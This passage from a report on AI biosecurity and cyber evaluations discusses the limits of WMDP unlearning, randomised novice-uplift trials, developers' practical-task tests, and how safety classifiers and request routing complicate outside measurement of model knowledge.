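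A score can also stay high because the model learned the answers from sources other than the texts a developer tried to remove. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether distinctive words from the correct answers appear in the collections of hazardous texts that accompany WMDP. The words appeared for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity ones, and many of those matches were coincidental. Unlearning based on these collections is therefore unlikely to remove every answer.

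The larger gap is between answering questions and carrying out a task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, they worked on five laboratory tasks that model parts of a virology workflow. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, chosen for their scores on biology benchmarks. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate systems that block hazardous requests.

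Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial couldn't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The people with models got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked, and a pooled analysis of the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. For one of the tasks, the models often gave wrong details that participants struggled to correct.

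Novices gained much more on written tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17% across a set of computer-based tests. On one short-answer virology test, it rose from 5.1% to 27.7%. The exception was a long-form virology test, where novices scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without them, not a reliable difference. An evaluator who had used only short questions would have expected models to help on the long task too, though these results don't show that short questions always exaggerate how much models help.

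Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, so their trial can't establish how much current models would help. It is still a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a direct estimate of risk.

### What developers test now

Anthropic's recent documents put more weight on complex tasks than on recall. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* justifies strict safeguards by saying that Claude Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give operational support on others. For cybersecurity, Anthropic compared the later Mythos 5.1 with earlier models on suites of practical tasks, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

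The safeguards also make it harder for outsiders to measure what a model knows. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 where its safety classifiers don't trigger, and about as well as the older Opus 4.8 where they do. As of August 2026, requests to Fable 5 about virology and several other subjects went to Opus 5. A virology test run on the public version of Fable 5 could therefore give a lower score that reflects Opus 5's knowledge.

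Outsiders have even less evidence about filtering. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed developers' public statements in 2025 and found that several companies mentioned removing harmful content from their training data. None gave precise details of what they had removed or how they had tested whether the filtering worked.
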